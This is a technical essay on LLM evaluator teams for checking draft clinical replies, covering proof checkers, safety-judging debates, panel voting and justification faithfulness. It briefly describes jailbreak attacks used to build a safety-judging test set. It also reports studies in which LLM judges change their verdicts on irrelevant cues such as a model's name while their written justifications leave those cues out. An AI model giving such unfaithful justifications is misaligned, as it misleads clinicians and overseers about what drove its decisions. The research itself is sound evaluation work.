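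Splitting the question into stages raised stage agreement by about six points. The reversed order, the rules and the extra evidence about which chunks were needed together added another ten. The version that went through the stages in order correctly identified no chunking errors. Leung and colleagues attribute this to missing context, since the model had no information at that step about the answer or what later happened to the chunks. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from better evidence rather than from separate roles. RAGEC also makes many more calls than a single prompt, and no comparison controls for the amount of computation.

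The single prompt was a weak baseline. The annotators attributed 161 of the 377 errors to retrieval, so always answering "retrieval" would have matched their labels 42.7% of the time, slightly more often than the single prompt did. RAGEC's agreement with the annotators works out to a kappa of about 0.41. Its designers also chose it because it agreed best with these labels, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

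A staged design typically fails when an early stage picks the wrong category. RAGEC attributed 40 of the 161 errors that people had assigned to retrieval to generation instead, so its final call had to choose from the wrong list of error types. The precedence rule may explain some of these cases. When just over half of the needed chunks are retrieved, RAGEC attributes the error to generation, while a person looking for the earliest fault could reasonably attribute it to retrieval because the other chunks are missing. Repeating the final call can't correct a mistake made at an earlier stage. RAGEC gave the same type in at least eight of ten runs for 76% of the errors, far more often than its answers matched the human labels.

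A staged design can also pass on unsupported confidence. In one of the failed forecasts in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, the later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

RAGEC was still good enough to guide repairs. It showed that chunks often separated a statement from its context and that searches often missed relevant passages. Leung and colleagues changed how the system split documents and passed more chunks to the generator, and wrong answers then fell from 832 to 534. Stage labels that are right 58% of the time can identify the worst component across hundreds of errors, but they are much less useful for explaining a single error to a clinician. RAGEC also can't explain errors at runtime, because it needs the correct answer.

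### Proposer and validator

In OSVerify, the proof checker by Nie and colleagues, one role looks for as many possible errors as it can, and another tries to dismiss them. Neither has access to the correct solution.

The proposer receives the problem and the proof. It examines the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and usually stops there. Each call focuses on one piece but includes the full text, so that the proposer doesn't object to a step justified earlier in the proof. It returns a list of alleged errors, which may be empty.

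The validator receives the problem, the proof and one alleged error, and chooses between "not real", "minor" and "substantial". It does this 16 times for each allegation. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any allegation received:

score = max over alleged errors *e* of P(validator calls *e* substantial)

OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold. The maximum makes sense because one fatal error is enough to sink a proof.

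The aim is to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting at most a fixed share of valid ones, such as 5%. Nie and colleagues count a valid proof as the positive case, so their "true negative rate" is an error check's sensitivity, and their "false negative rate" is its false alarm rate. They compared OSVerify with a plain judge that reads the whole proof 16 times and votes. Both used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They chose a relatively weak model to imitate problems beyond a checker's own ability. The figures below are the shares of invalid proofs rejected when at most 5% of valid proofs were rejected.

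| Test set | Invalid / valid proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 58 / 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 163 / 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 59 / 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

A difference of this size saves experts a lot of reading. Write *p* for the share of proofs that are valid, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-alarm rate. If experts read everything that passes, the number of proofs they read for each valid one they find is:

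1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

If one proof in ten is valid and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones, Putnam100's sensitivities give 6.8 proofs with voting and 3.8 with OSVerify.

The test sets have only 35 to 50 valid proofs each, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows just one or two. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the test sets, which favours both methods. They then repeated the Putnam test with a threshold set on 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and two of the 50 valid ones. Voting couldn't reject any proofs, because too many of the 100 valid solutions had been unanimously voted invalid.

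Of the results in this section, OSVerify's is the best evidence that dividing the work helps in itself, because neither more computation nor extra information explains its gain over voting. At about 128,000 tokens per proof (a token is a word or part of a word), OSVerify rejected 86.2% of Putnam100's invalid proofs and voting rejected 41.4%. Raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 did not help voting. Both methods start from the same problem and proof, and the same model fills both roles, but the model answers a different question. On FirstProof-Eval, Nie and colleagues found that the model scored a randomly chosen bad item above a randomly chosen good one 68% of the time when it judged whole proofs and 90% of the time when it judged specific alleged errors.

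It tends to fail in two ways. First, like RAEC's classification call, the validator can only consider errors that an earlier call has found. On Hard2Verify, training the validator brought no improvement because it was already confirming nearly everything useful that the proposer had found. Second, because the method takes the maximum, every additional allegation adds another chance of a false alarm. If the validator has an independent 2% chance of wrongly confirming each baseless allegation, three of them give a valid proof a 6% chance of rejection, and ten give it an 18% chance. In the test with the separately chosen threshold, two official Putnam solutions received an objection that the validator marked as fatal all 16 times.

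Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the validator to distinguish fatal errors from minor or imaginary ones. When they allowed no false rejections on Putnam100, the untrained validator rejected none of the invalid proofs, while the trained one rejected 85.8%.

A clinic could divide the work of checking drafted replies in the same way. One LLM call would list everything that might be wrong with the reply about the calf, and another would decide whether each point was worth a doctor's attention.

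The Putnam figures probably wouldn't carry over, though. Looking closely at each piece can expose a flawed step in a proof but not a missing warning, so the proposer would also need instructions to look for omissions. OSVerify also used about 187,000 tokens per proof on Hard2Verify, which is too many for some uses.

### Specialists with a critic and an arbiter

Another option is to give each evaluator its own kind of error to look for and let them respond to one another. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, a separate group from the Stanford researchers, built a team of this kind to decide whether a chatbot's response to a harmful request is safe. It has four roles:

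- The auditor compares the response with written safety rules.
- The vulnerability detector looks for risks the rules don't cover, such as euphemisms or partial instructions.
- The critic challenges both of them and suggests changes.
- The arbiter reads the whole exchange and gives the final verdict.

In each round, the auditor and the detector return "safe" or "unsafe" with an analysis, and the critic responds. The exchange ends when they agree or after three rounds, so one case can take ten calls.

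In one example, a user asks how to make a "magic water" that lets people see their ancestors, and the chatbot mentions a ritual tea and recommends books on herbalism. The auditor finds no forbidden words and labels the response safe. The detector recognises a euphemism for a hallucinogenic drug. After the critic objects that the auditor relied too heavily on keywords, the auditor changes its verdict, and the arbiter labels the response unsafe.

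The main test set has 800 difficult cases. The researchers ran 17 attack methods against four chat models and had GPT-5 assess the results. They kept cases that GPT-5 marked as uncertain, and three experts labelled them by majority vote. All three experts agreed 94% of the time on a sample of 50.

RADAR's accuracy on the 800 cases was 97.4%, 7.2 percentage points higher than the 90.2% of the best single evaluator, Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's safety classifier. The claimed improvement of 28.87% appears to be a relative gain on a different test set, DiaSafety, where accuracy rose 17.7 percentage points, from 61.3% to 79.0%.

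Chen, Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each one contributed:

| | Prompts | Exchange | Final decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RADAR | Four roles | Structured debate | Arbiter | 97.4% |
| Without roles | One shared prompt | Free debate | Majority vote | 92.6% |
| Without debate | Single-evaluator prompt | None | Majority vote | 91.8% |

Free debate without roles gained only 0.8 points over independent votes, or about six cases in 800. Adding the roles gained another 4.8 points, but this step also replaced the majority vote with an arbiter and gave the auditor safety guidelines. The role prompts also identified the request as harmful and described common ways of disguising such requests. The single-evaluator prompt had none of this information.

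The roles may well help, but the same information in one prompt might have produced much of the gain. The evaluation lacks a comparison with a single model that gets the guidelines, the list of tactics and as many calls as RADAR makes. The next section covers equal-budget tests of debate, which address part of this question.

The researchers chose the settings on the same 800 cases, which raises a further doubt. They tried two to five rounds and one to three copies of the auditor and detector. Accuracy peaked at four rounds, but they used three and called that optimal. Extra copies made little difference, and three copies did slightly worse than fewer, possibly because they reinforced each other's mistakes.

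RADAR uses models from four different developers, partly to counter the risk that a model judges its own responses too leniently. When judging its own responses, each of the four models missed more unsafe ones than RADAR did. But RADAR was better than single evaluators in general, so this doesn't show that the models were more lenient towards their own responses. The accuracy figures are mixed. Grok 3 was the least accurate of six chat models at judging Grok 3's responses, while GPT-5 judged its own responses more accurately than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

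Evaluators in this design typically fail by agreeing on the wrong answer. The pressure that led to the auditor's correction in the "magic water" case could just as easily lead an evaluator to abandon a correct verdict. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a forecast in which criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. This is a single case, but storing every evaluator's first verdict is an easy precaution, and it would let the designers count how often discussion improved or worsened the verdicts.

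### A planner that calls tools

The designs above run their steps in a largely fixed order. A planner instead receives the draft and a list of tools, and chooses what to look up as it goes. For the man with the swollen calf, it might retrieve the date of his operation, check whether he takes a blood thinner, and search for the clinic's rule on calf swelling. It outputs a verdict and a record of what it looked up, which a clinician can check.

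Most of the benefit should come from extra context, since the tools supply facts that the message and the draft don't contain. A fair test would therefore give a plain judge the same facts. If an ordinary program can always add the date of the operation to the prompt, a planner may add nothing. Planning is more useful when the relevant facts vary widely between cases. The benchmark scores that You and colleagues collected give little reason to expect a general advantage.

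Some tools can give a conclusive answer. A formal proof checker such as Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows, provided someone first translates the proof into its language. Nie and colleagues withheld such checkers to imitate fields that have none. Medicine also lacks them for most of what matters in a reply to a patient.

A planner can fail by never looking up the decisive fact. The taxonomy in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* has several codes that fit this design well. In the clinic, the planner might not realise that it can search the escalation rules ("undiscovered capability"). It might find that the operation was nine days ago and approve the draft anyway ("delegation without integration"). Or it might search for whether swelling is normal after knee surgery, a narrower question than whether this patient needs an examination, and get a reassuring answer ("scope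 distortion").

A planner's output also has to be readable by other programs. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for multi-agent methods, examines a system called AgentVerse, in which an LLM must first recruit a set number of agents in a required format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, formatting errors caused 53% of the failures on one benchmark and 57% on another. The researchers picked this case because it was an outlier, and stronger models probably make fewer such errors. But any evaluator team that passes structured results between calls can fail in the same way, so its designers have to decide what happens to a draft when the verdict is unreadable. For the reply about the calf, the safe choice is to flag it for the clinician.

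## Combining judgements from several models

Another way to build a team is to give several evaluators the same question and combine their answers. If three evaluators read the reply about the swollen calf and only one flags it, the rule for combining their verdicts determines whether the clinician gets a warning.

### Rules for counting votes

With three evaluators, a clinic can flag a draft if any of them flags it (the any-flag rule), if at least two do (majority vote), or only if all three do (the all-flag rule). In the invented clinic from earlier, 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty. Suppose each evaluator has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their mistakes are independent.

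| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 90% | 80 | 90 |
| Any-flag | 99.2% | 72.9% | 99 | 244 |
| Majority | 89.6% | 97.2% | 90 | 25 |
| All-flag | 51.2% | 99.9% | 51 | 1 |

The any-flag rule misses an error only when all three evaluators miss it. If each evaluator independently misses 20% of errors, the rule misses 0.2³, or 0.8%. But it also passes every false alarm to the clinician. The all-flag rule raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Majority vote reduces both compared with a single evaluator.

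A clinic could reasonably use different rules for different errors. The any-flag rule suits missed escalations, where overlooking an error is dangerous, and the all-flag rule suits a check that blocks drafts. The experiments below tested only votes and debates, so the case for these two rules rests on arithmetic alone.

A weighted vote gives more reliable evaluators more influence. The program adds up the weights of the evaluators that flag a draft, then flags it if the total reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. With three evaluators weighted 1 each, thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 reproduce the other rules, which require a flag from any one evaluator, a majority or all three. If one evaluator has a weight of 3 and the other two have 1 each, a decision by majority of the weight always matches the first evaluator's judgement, so the other two add expense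 without changing the result.

The same rules can apply to each error code separately. For example, a team could keep every code that at least two of three evaluators assign, which might reduce the over-labelling seen in RAEC. But with 59 codes, all three evaluators may assign different codes, so the team also needs a rule for ties (discussed further in the section on validation).

Debate has no comparable formula, because evaluators can change their verdicts after reading one another's reasoning. These changes lower sensitivity if evaluators tend to drop correct objections, and lower specificity if they tend to adopt false ones.

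### The jury theorem

The argument for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that each voter is right with probability *p*, that *p* is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. The majority is then right more often as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For an odd number of voters, *k*:

P(majority is right) = Σ C(*k*, *m*) *p*^*m* (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *m*), summed from *m* = (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*

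Here C(*k*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* voters from *k*. If each voter is right 70% of the time, three voters reach 78% and nine reach 90%.

An error check has to meet the first condition on faulty drafts and error-free drafts separately. If independent evaluators each catch only 40% of missed escalations, a majority vote of three catches 35% and a majority vote of nine catches 27%. The any-flag rule with three evaluators would catch 78%. A 40% catch rate could easily occur in practice, since the plain version of the Stanford checker caught between 40% and 58% of faulty drafts.

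The second condition is harder to meet. Evaluators trained on largely the same text may all have learned that swelling is normal after knee surgery. They would then tend to miss the blood clot together, and voting would not correct the mistake.

### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far LLM judges fall short of independence. The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones could be more or less independent.

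The main task was natural language inference. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two short texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses between two hypotheses. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. Every item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

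For each of the 36 pairs of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 1 if two judges are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average across pairs on MNLI was 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of votes. If each vote has variance *v* and the average correlation is *r*, the average of *k* votes has variance (*v*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives:

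n_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

By this measure, the nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. At the same correlation, five judges would be equivalent to 1.95 independent judges, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The effective number describes the variance of the average vote, so it can't simply replace *k* in the jury theorem. To find the loss in accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel in which the nine judges voted independently but each kept its actual rates of confusing one label with another, estimated separately for easy, medium and hard items.

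| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual panel, majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on MNLI and better on the other two datasets, but Kohli needed the correct labels to tell which judge was best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI but scored 68.3% on MNLI, nearly four points below the panel. Similarly, a clinic that chose its judge by testing on one kind of message could end up with one that does worse than a panel on another kind.

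The nine judges were also right on only 90.9% of the 319 MNLI items on which they all agreed, whereas independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that a person should review a case, but unanimous verdicts were wrong too often to justify skipping review.

More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%, while the Dawid-Skene method lowered it to 70.7%. Dawid-Skene estimates each judge's reliability from patterns of agreement, without correct labels, so it can overrate judges that make the same errors. Neither method closed more than 11% of the shortfall on any dataset.

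A third method used the correlations to set the weights. It raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI.

Choosing models from different developers did not reliably keep judges from making the same errors. On MNLI, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Prompting the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Removing one judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

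The judges shared errors even on items with a clearer answer. On the 179 of 1,000 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes was still only 2.67. Many of the other items have no clear answer. If people split almost evenly on an item and the judges all choose the slightly less popular label, the study counts that as a shared error.

A more serious limit for evaluator teams is that the task was language inference, not error typing. Deciding whether one text follows from another is similar to checking a draft's claim against the patient's record, but it doesn't involve noticing a missing warning or choosing among dozens of codes. The effective number on RewardBench was 1.99, which is some evidence that the problem extends beyond inference.

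### What correlation does to the clinic's team

The clinic's figures can be used to estimate how much a correlation of 0.391 would reduce the team's accuracy. Suppose the three evaluators give identical verdicts on a random 39.1% of drafts, where they are as accurate as a single evaluator, and judge the rest independently. Many other patterns of agreement could produce the same correlation.

| Rule | Errors caught if independent | Errors caught if correlated | False alarms if independent | False alarms if correlated |
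|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 99 | 92 | 244 | 184 |
| Majority | 90 | 86 | 25 | 51 |
| All-flag | 51 | 62 | 1 | 36 |

Majority vote still does better than a single evaluator, which catches 80 errors and raises 90 false alarms, because the three evaluators are equally good. Kohli's judges were unequal, so weaker judges could outvote the strongest. Correlation increases false alarms most under the all-flag rule, from one to 36. A clinic that blocks draft replies only when all evaluators flag them could therefore block many more sound replies than it expected.

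The clinic can measure the correlation on its own labelled drafts. Kohli's estimate settled after 200 to 300 items, but an error check needs separate estimates for faulty and error-free drafts. If 10% of drafts are faulty, the clinic would need to label about 2,000 to collect 200 faulty ones.

### The case for panels

The usual argument for LLM panels comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries*, a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues. Their Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL) combined three models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Kohli reports that panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges across six datasets.

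Kohli argues that PoLL compared panels with the average individual judge, not the best one, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel beat the average by 4.5 points but the best judge by only 0.2.

A panel is therefore a reasonable way for a clinic that has no labels and can't tell which judge is best to avoid relying on a poor one. With enough labelled errors, it makes more sense to find the best single judge first, then add a second only if it catches errors the first one misses.

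Voting also adds little when all the judges are good. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each judge used a reference answer to decide whether another model's solution to a question was correct. Every configuration made 64,824 judgements on mathematics, science and general reasoning.

Laddha and colleagues tested all ten possible three-judge panels from the top five judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4. The difference is about 39 more correct judgements, which is well within sampling error. Seven of the ten panels did worse than Phi-4 alone.

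For the three best judges, 60% to 65% of errors came from accepting a wrong answer, the equivalent of a missed diagnosis in a clinic. A majority vote can't correct this tendency if most of the judges share it.

SLMJury's task is close to error detection, since the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on output it didn't produce. The big difference is that SLMJury's judges had a reference answer, which a runtime check doesn't have. They also didn't have to name the type of error.

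### Debate at equal cost

"Debate" has a narrower meaning than "multi-agent". In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a review of 141 studies, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) define it as at least two AI agents discussing the same task and able to present opposing arguments over several rounds, which excludes one-way feedback. RADAR's exchange between specialists fits this definition, but OSVerify's proposer and validator don't, so the results below are not evidence against OSVerify.

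The review also found that in most systems, every agent reads the others' full answers and a vote decides the result. Researchers adopted this design largely by convention rather than after systematic comparison.

A debate between three agents over three rounds takes nine calls, so it should beat a single call even if the discussion is useless. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared such debates with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The comparison used 23 open-weight models and 100 problems per task.

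| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Mean | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate scored four points higher than a single answer, and voting scored slightly higher still. The only clear difference in their scores was on commonsense questions, where voting was 2.3 points ahead. Debate also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because the agents had to reread the growing transcript.

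Even when teams mixed different models, debate did no better than voting without discussion. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4%, compared with 89.4% for votes over nine answers from the same models. Debate did correct mistakes. Helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one, and most of the benefit came from the first exchange.

These results weaken the case for RADAR's debate, but they don't show whether its specialist roles help. Ferreira and colleagues also tested personas, and three nearly identical ones reduced debate accuracy by four to seven points on three of the tasks. But these personas were styles of reasoning, such as a "Zen master communicating in koans", whereas a specialist role can specify which errors an evaluator should look for.

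Long debates can also fail because they run out of space. In some runs, the transcript filled the space available for the model's input and output, and the agents returned empty answers. Debate appeared to trail comparable votes by 1.84 points before Ferreira and colleagues fixed this, but the difference was only 0.06 points afterwards. A clinic whose models debate drafts alongside long patient records would need to watch for the same problem.

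In SLMJury, debate made judging worse. The best debate used three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and scored 87.04%, which is 0.77 points below what Qwen3-4B scored alone with fewer calls (87.81%). It also scored 2.51 points below the best single judge, Phi-4, but that comparison is less fair because none of the top five judges took part in any debate. When the copies disagreed at first, debate led the correct one to adopt the wrong verdict in 35% to 40% of cases.

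The best debate between different models scored 84.52%, which was also above its members' solo average of 83.6% and below the strongest member's 87.81%. Laddha and colleagues did not compare the debates with votes by the same members, so some of the shortfall against the strongest member may come from weaker partners rather than from the discussion.

### A small gain on a labelling task

The most favourable test of debate used a task that looks more like assigning error codes. *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) gave models a product's photo and title and asked for an attribute that the text didn't state, such as a dress's neckline. The models had to choose from a fixed list, which had about six options on average. The test covered 1,610 products.

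Huang and Caragea compared a majority vote over ten independent GPT-4o answers with a five-round debate between two GPT-4o agents, which also takes ten calls. A single answer scored 85.68%, the vote 86.69% and the debate 87.91%.

That gain of 1.22 points is probably too high. The 87.91% exactly matches the average of the debate's best-round scores in the five product categories. A separate table gives the same two-agent, five-round debate 86.83%, which is 0.14 points above the vote, but the category scores in that table average 87.21%, so the gain may be closer to half a point. With five agents and two rounds, which also takes ten calls, debate scored 86.15%, below the vote.

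Stopping the debate early worked better. Two agents that answered once and then exchanged views once scored 87.42% with four calls, 0.73 points above the ten-call vote. This is the best sign that debate can help with labelling, but the gain is only about 12 more products labelled correctly. Huang and Caragea also compared several debate lengths on the same test set, which tends to inflate the best score.

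In the debates that helped, the agents often combined different evidence. For example, a pendant looked round in the photo, but one agent pointed out that the title gave a single length and that the pendant was taller than wide. The other agent then changed its answer to "oval", which was correct. Debate could also introduce errors. In one case, an agent that had correctly identified an ankle boot switched to "knee high" after reading a confident but mistaken argument.

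Choosing a label from a fixed list is more like error classification than answering exam questions is. But each attribute had one correct value, and the evidence for it was usually in the photo or title. A reply to a patient can contain several errors at once, and the most important evidence may be that a sentence is missing.

Huang and Caragea recommend using a single round by default and a second only when necessary. A clinic could collect independent verdicts first and allow one exchange only when they conflict, so most drafts would avoid the extra delay.

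## Writing justifications and testing whether they hold

Nobody scored RAEC's justifications, and a single score would not have been enough, because a justification can be good in one respect and bad in another. It is *accurate* if its factual claims are true. It *supports* the label if what it describes meets the definition of the error. It is *faithful* if it reports what led the evaluator to that label.

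Suppose an evaluator flags the draft about the swollen calf as "Missed Escalation of Care" and justifies the label by saying that the swelling is new and the draft does not advise same-day assessment. The justification is accurate because both statements are true, and it supports the label because together they meet the code's definition.

Now suppose that the clinic's software also sends the evaluator the name of the model that wrote each draft, and that an older model wrote this one. An engineer changes only the name, to that of a newer model, and runs the check several more times, and the evaluator passes the draft every time. The name made the difference, although the swelling may have contributed too, and the justification doesn't mention the name. No clinician could discover this by reading the justification, because everything in it is true. When the newer model makes the same omission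 a week later, the evaluator won't flag it.

### Reason first or label first

An LLM generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so the visible reason can influence the label only if the prompt asks for the reason first. Many recent models generate hidden reasoning before either one, which makes the effect of the order less clear. Putting the reason first doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a model that already leans towards a label can produce reasons to suit it.

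The order also affects label quality, but the evidence is mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained themselves before giving a verdict with the same judges giving only a verdict. Without the explanation, judgements generally became less consistent on the easier cases. On harder cases, weaker models often did much worse, while a few of the strongest did about the same or slightly better.

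*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found the opposite for one 32-billion-parameter judge, which agreed better with human annotators when it gave its score before its explanation. Stopping after the score also cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right 96.5% of the time with the default amount of reasoning and 96.4% with a low amount. I expect the better order of score and explanation to depend on the model, and a clinic can easily try both on its own labelled drafts.

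In a third arrangement, a separate explaining agent receives the label and the draft and writes a reason for the clinician. It can write more clearly than a classifier that also has to fill in codes and confidence scores. But unless the classifier passes on a record of why it chose the label, the explaining agent can only find a plausible reason, and if the label is wrong, it has to defend a mistake. The prompt should therefore let it answer that nothing in the draft supports the label, which makes it at least a weak check on the classifier.

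### Quoting the evidence

Accuracy is the easiest property to enforce. The prompt can require a verbatim quotation for every factual statement, and an ordinary program can search for each quotation in the patient's message, the draft or the record.

*VERDI* (2026) automates several such checks on a judge's written reasoning without further LLM calls. One compares each quotation with the source and accepts it if at least 80% of the tokens match. Another looks for phrases such as "not supported" in each step and compares the step's conclusion with the final verdict. A judge that finds four claims unsupported and then approves the text would do badly on this second check.

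The 80% threshold tolerates small copying errors, but it is risky for short clinical quotations. If the patient wrote "The swelling has not gone down since yesterday" and the evaluator quotes him without the "not", every word of the quotation still appears in the source. Exact matching that ignores only spacing and punctuation would be safer here.

A genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim attached to it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines clinical answers that cite guidelines, gives an LLM judge detailed rules for checking this. The judge may use only the quotation as evidence, not outside knowledge. If the quotation contradicts any point in the claim, the verdict is "contradicted", even if the quotation supports other points. When the judge can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one less favorable to the claim.

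The rules also separate a claim that *overstates* a point in the quotation from one that *adds* a point the quotation doesn't cover. Suppose the clinic's protocol reads "New calf swelling after surgery: same-day assessment". A justification overstates this if it cites the protocol as requiring an ambulance, and adds to it if it cites the protocol as also requiring a blood test. The two errors need different fixes, because another source may support the blood test, but the ambulance claim has to be corrected.

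Omissions are hard to document because the evaluator can't quote missing text. For a missing warning, it can quote the part of the message that calls for one and the rule that requires it. A person or another LLM call then has to confirm that the draft doesn't give the warning in different words.

### A second pass over each finding

*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a Google platform that generates artificial company databases for testing AI agents, pairs evidence with a requirement in this way. LLMs turn descriptions of business events, such as daily sales at a coffee shop, into programs that fill the database. Ordinary code then checks the results for nine types of error that fixed rules can detect, and an LLM judge, Claude Opus 5.5, checks for five that depend on the meaning of the description.

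In the judge's first pass, it reads the description, the program and the data, then proposes possible defects. Each one needs a verbatim quotation of the evidence and another of the requirement that the program broke. The second pass checks four things about each proposed defect:

- The quoted evidence exists word for word.
- The quoted requirement really demands the behaviour in question.
- The defect fits the definition of the error type.
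- The defect would change the answer to a query or break a dependency that the description specifies.

A clinic could use almost the same list. In the calf example, the second pass would look up the patient's sentence about swelling, read the protocol, compare the finding with the definition of a missed escalation, and check whether the omission could affect his care. The first check tests accuracy and the next two test support, but none of the four tests faithfulness. The last filters out trivial findings, which might have helped with RAEC's excess of codes.

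SynthCorp also handles omissions sensibly. An LLM lists the outputs that each description requires, and the evaluation matches the judge's findings against that list. The equivalent for patient messages would be to list what an adequate reply must contain before anyone looks for faults in the draft.

Zhang and colleagues report the defects that survived both passes but no comparison with human reviewers, so it is unclear how many real defects the second pass discarded or how many false ones it let through. The main text mentions a single call, while the appendix describes two passes, so the second pass may not start with a fresh context. A fresh call would be preferable because it would have less of the first pass's reasoning to agree with.

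### Testing what drove the verdict

The engineer's experiment with the model name is the basic test of faithfulness. Researchers change a cue that should be irrelevant, keep the text the same, and see whether the verdict changes. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), the cues suggested that a human, an expert or an LLM had written a response, or that the response was old or new. Swapping them shifted GPT-4o's verdicts and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the cues and usually cited content quality instead.

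*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses two measures that a clinic could copy. The verdict shift rate is how often the verdict changes when the cue does. The cue acknowledgement rate is how often the justification mentions the cue. If the clinic runs 200 drafts twice, changing only the model name, and 24 verdicts change, the shift rate is 12%. If two of those 24 justifications mention the model name, the other 22 leave out its influence. LLM verdicts can also vary by chance, so the clinic should also run the same drafts twice without changing anything. If ten verdicts still differ, the name probably accounts for only about 14 of the 24.

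Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, carried out a more elaborate version with five small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They call a judge cue-invariant if irrelevant cues change neither its verdicts nor the measurable properties of its explanations. With *X* for the texts and *C* for the cue, the condition on verdicts is:

P(verdict | *X*, *C*) = P(verdict | *X*)

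Each judge compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, one LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The researchers varied the labels on the summaries. The blind condition had no labels. In other conditions, the researchers attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to a traditional program, swapped those labels, or attached a credible but meaningless badge. In another, they showed swapped labels and then revealed the original ones.

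They also compared three prompts. The baseline asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The structured prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, had the judge collect notes with quotations on each criterion, then score the summaries using only those notes, which were locked before scoring. The table gives the number of ties per 1,000 pairs, as a range across the five models.

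| | No labels | Original labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Structured criteria | 710–840 | 76–215 | 71–210 | 95–240 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 824–937 | 825–925 | 823–923 | 816–928 |

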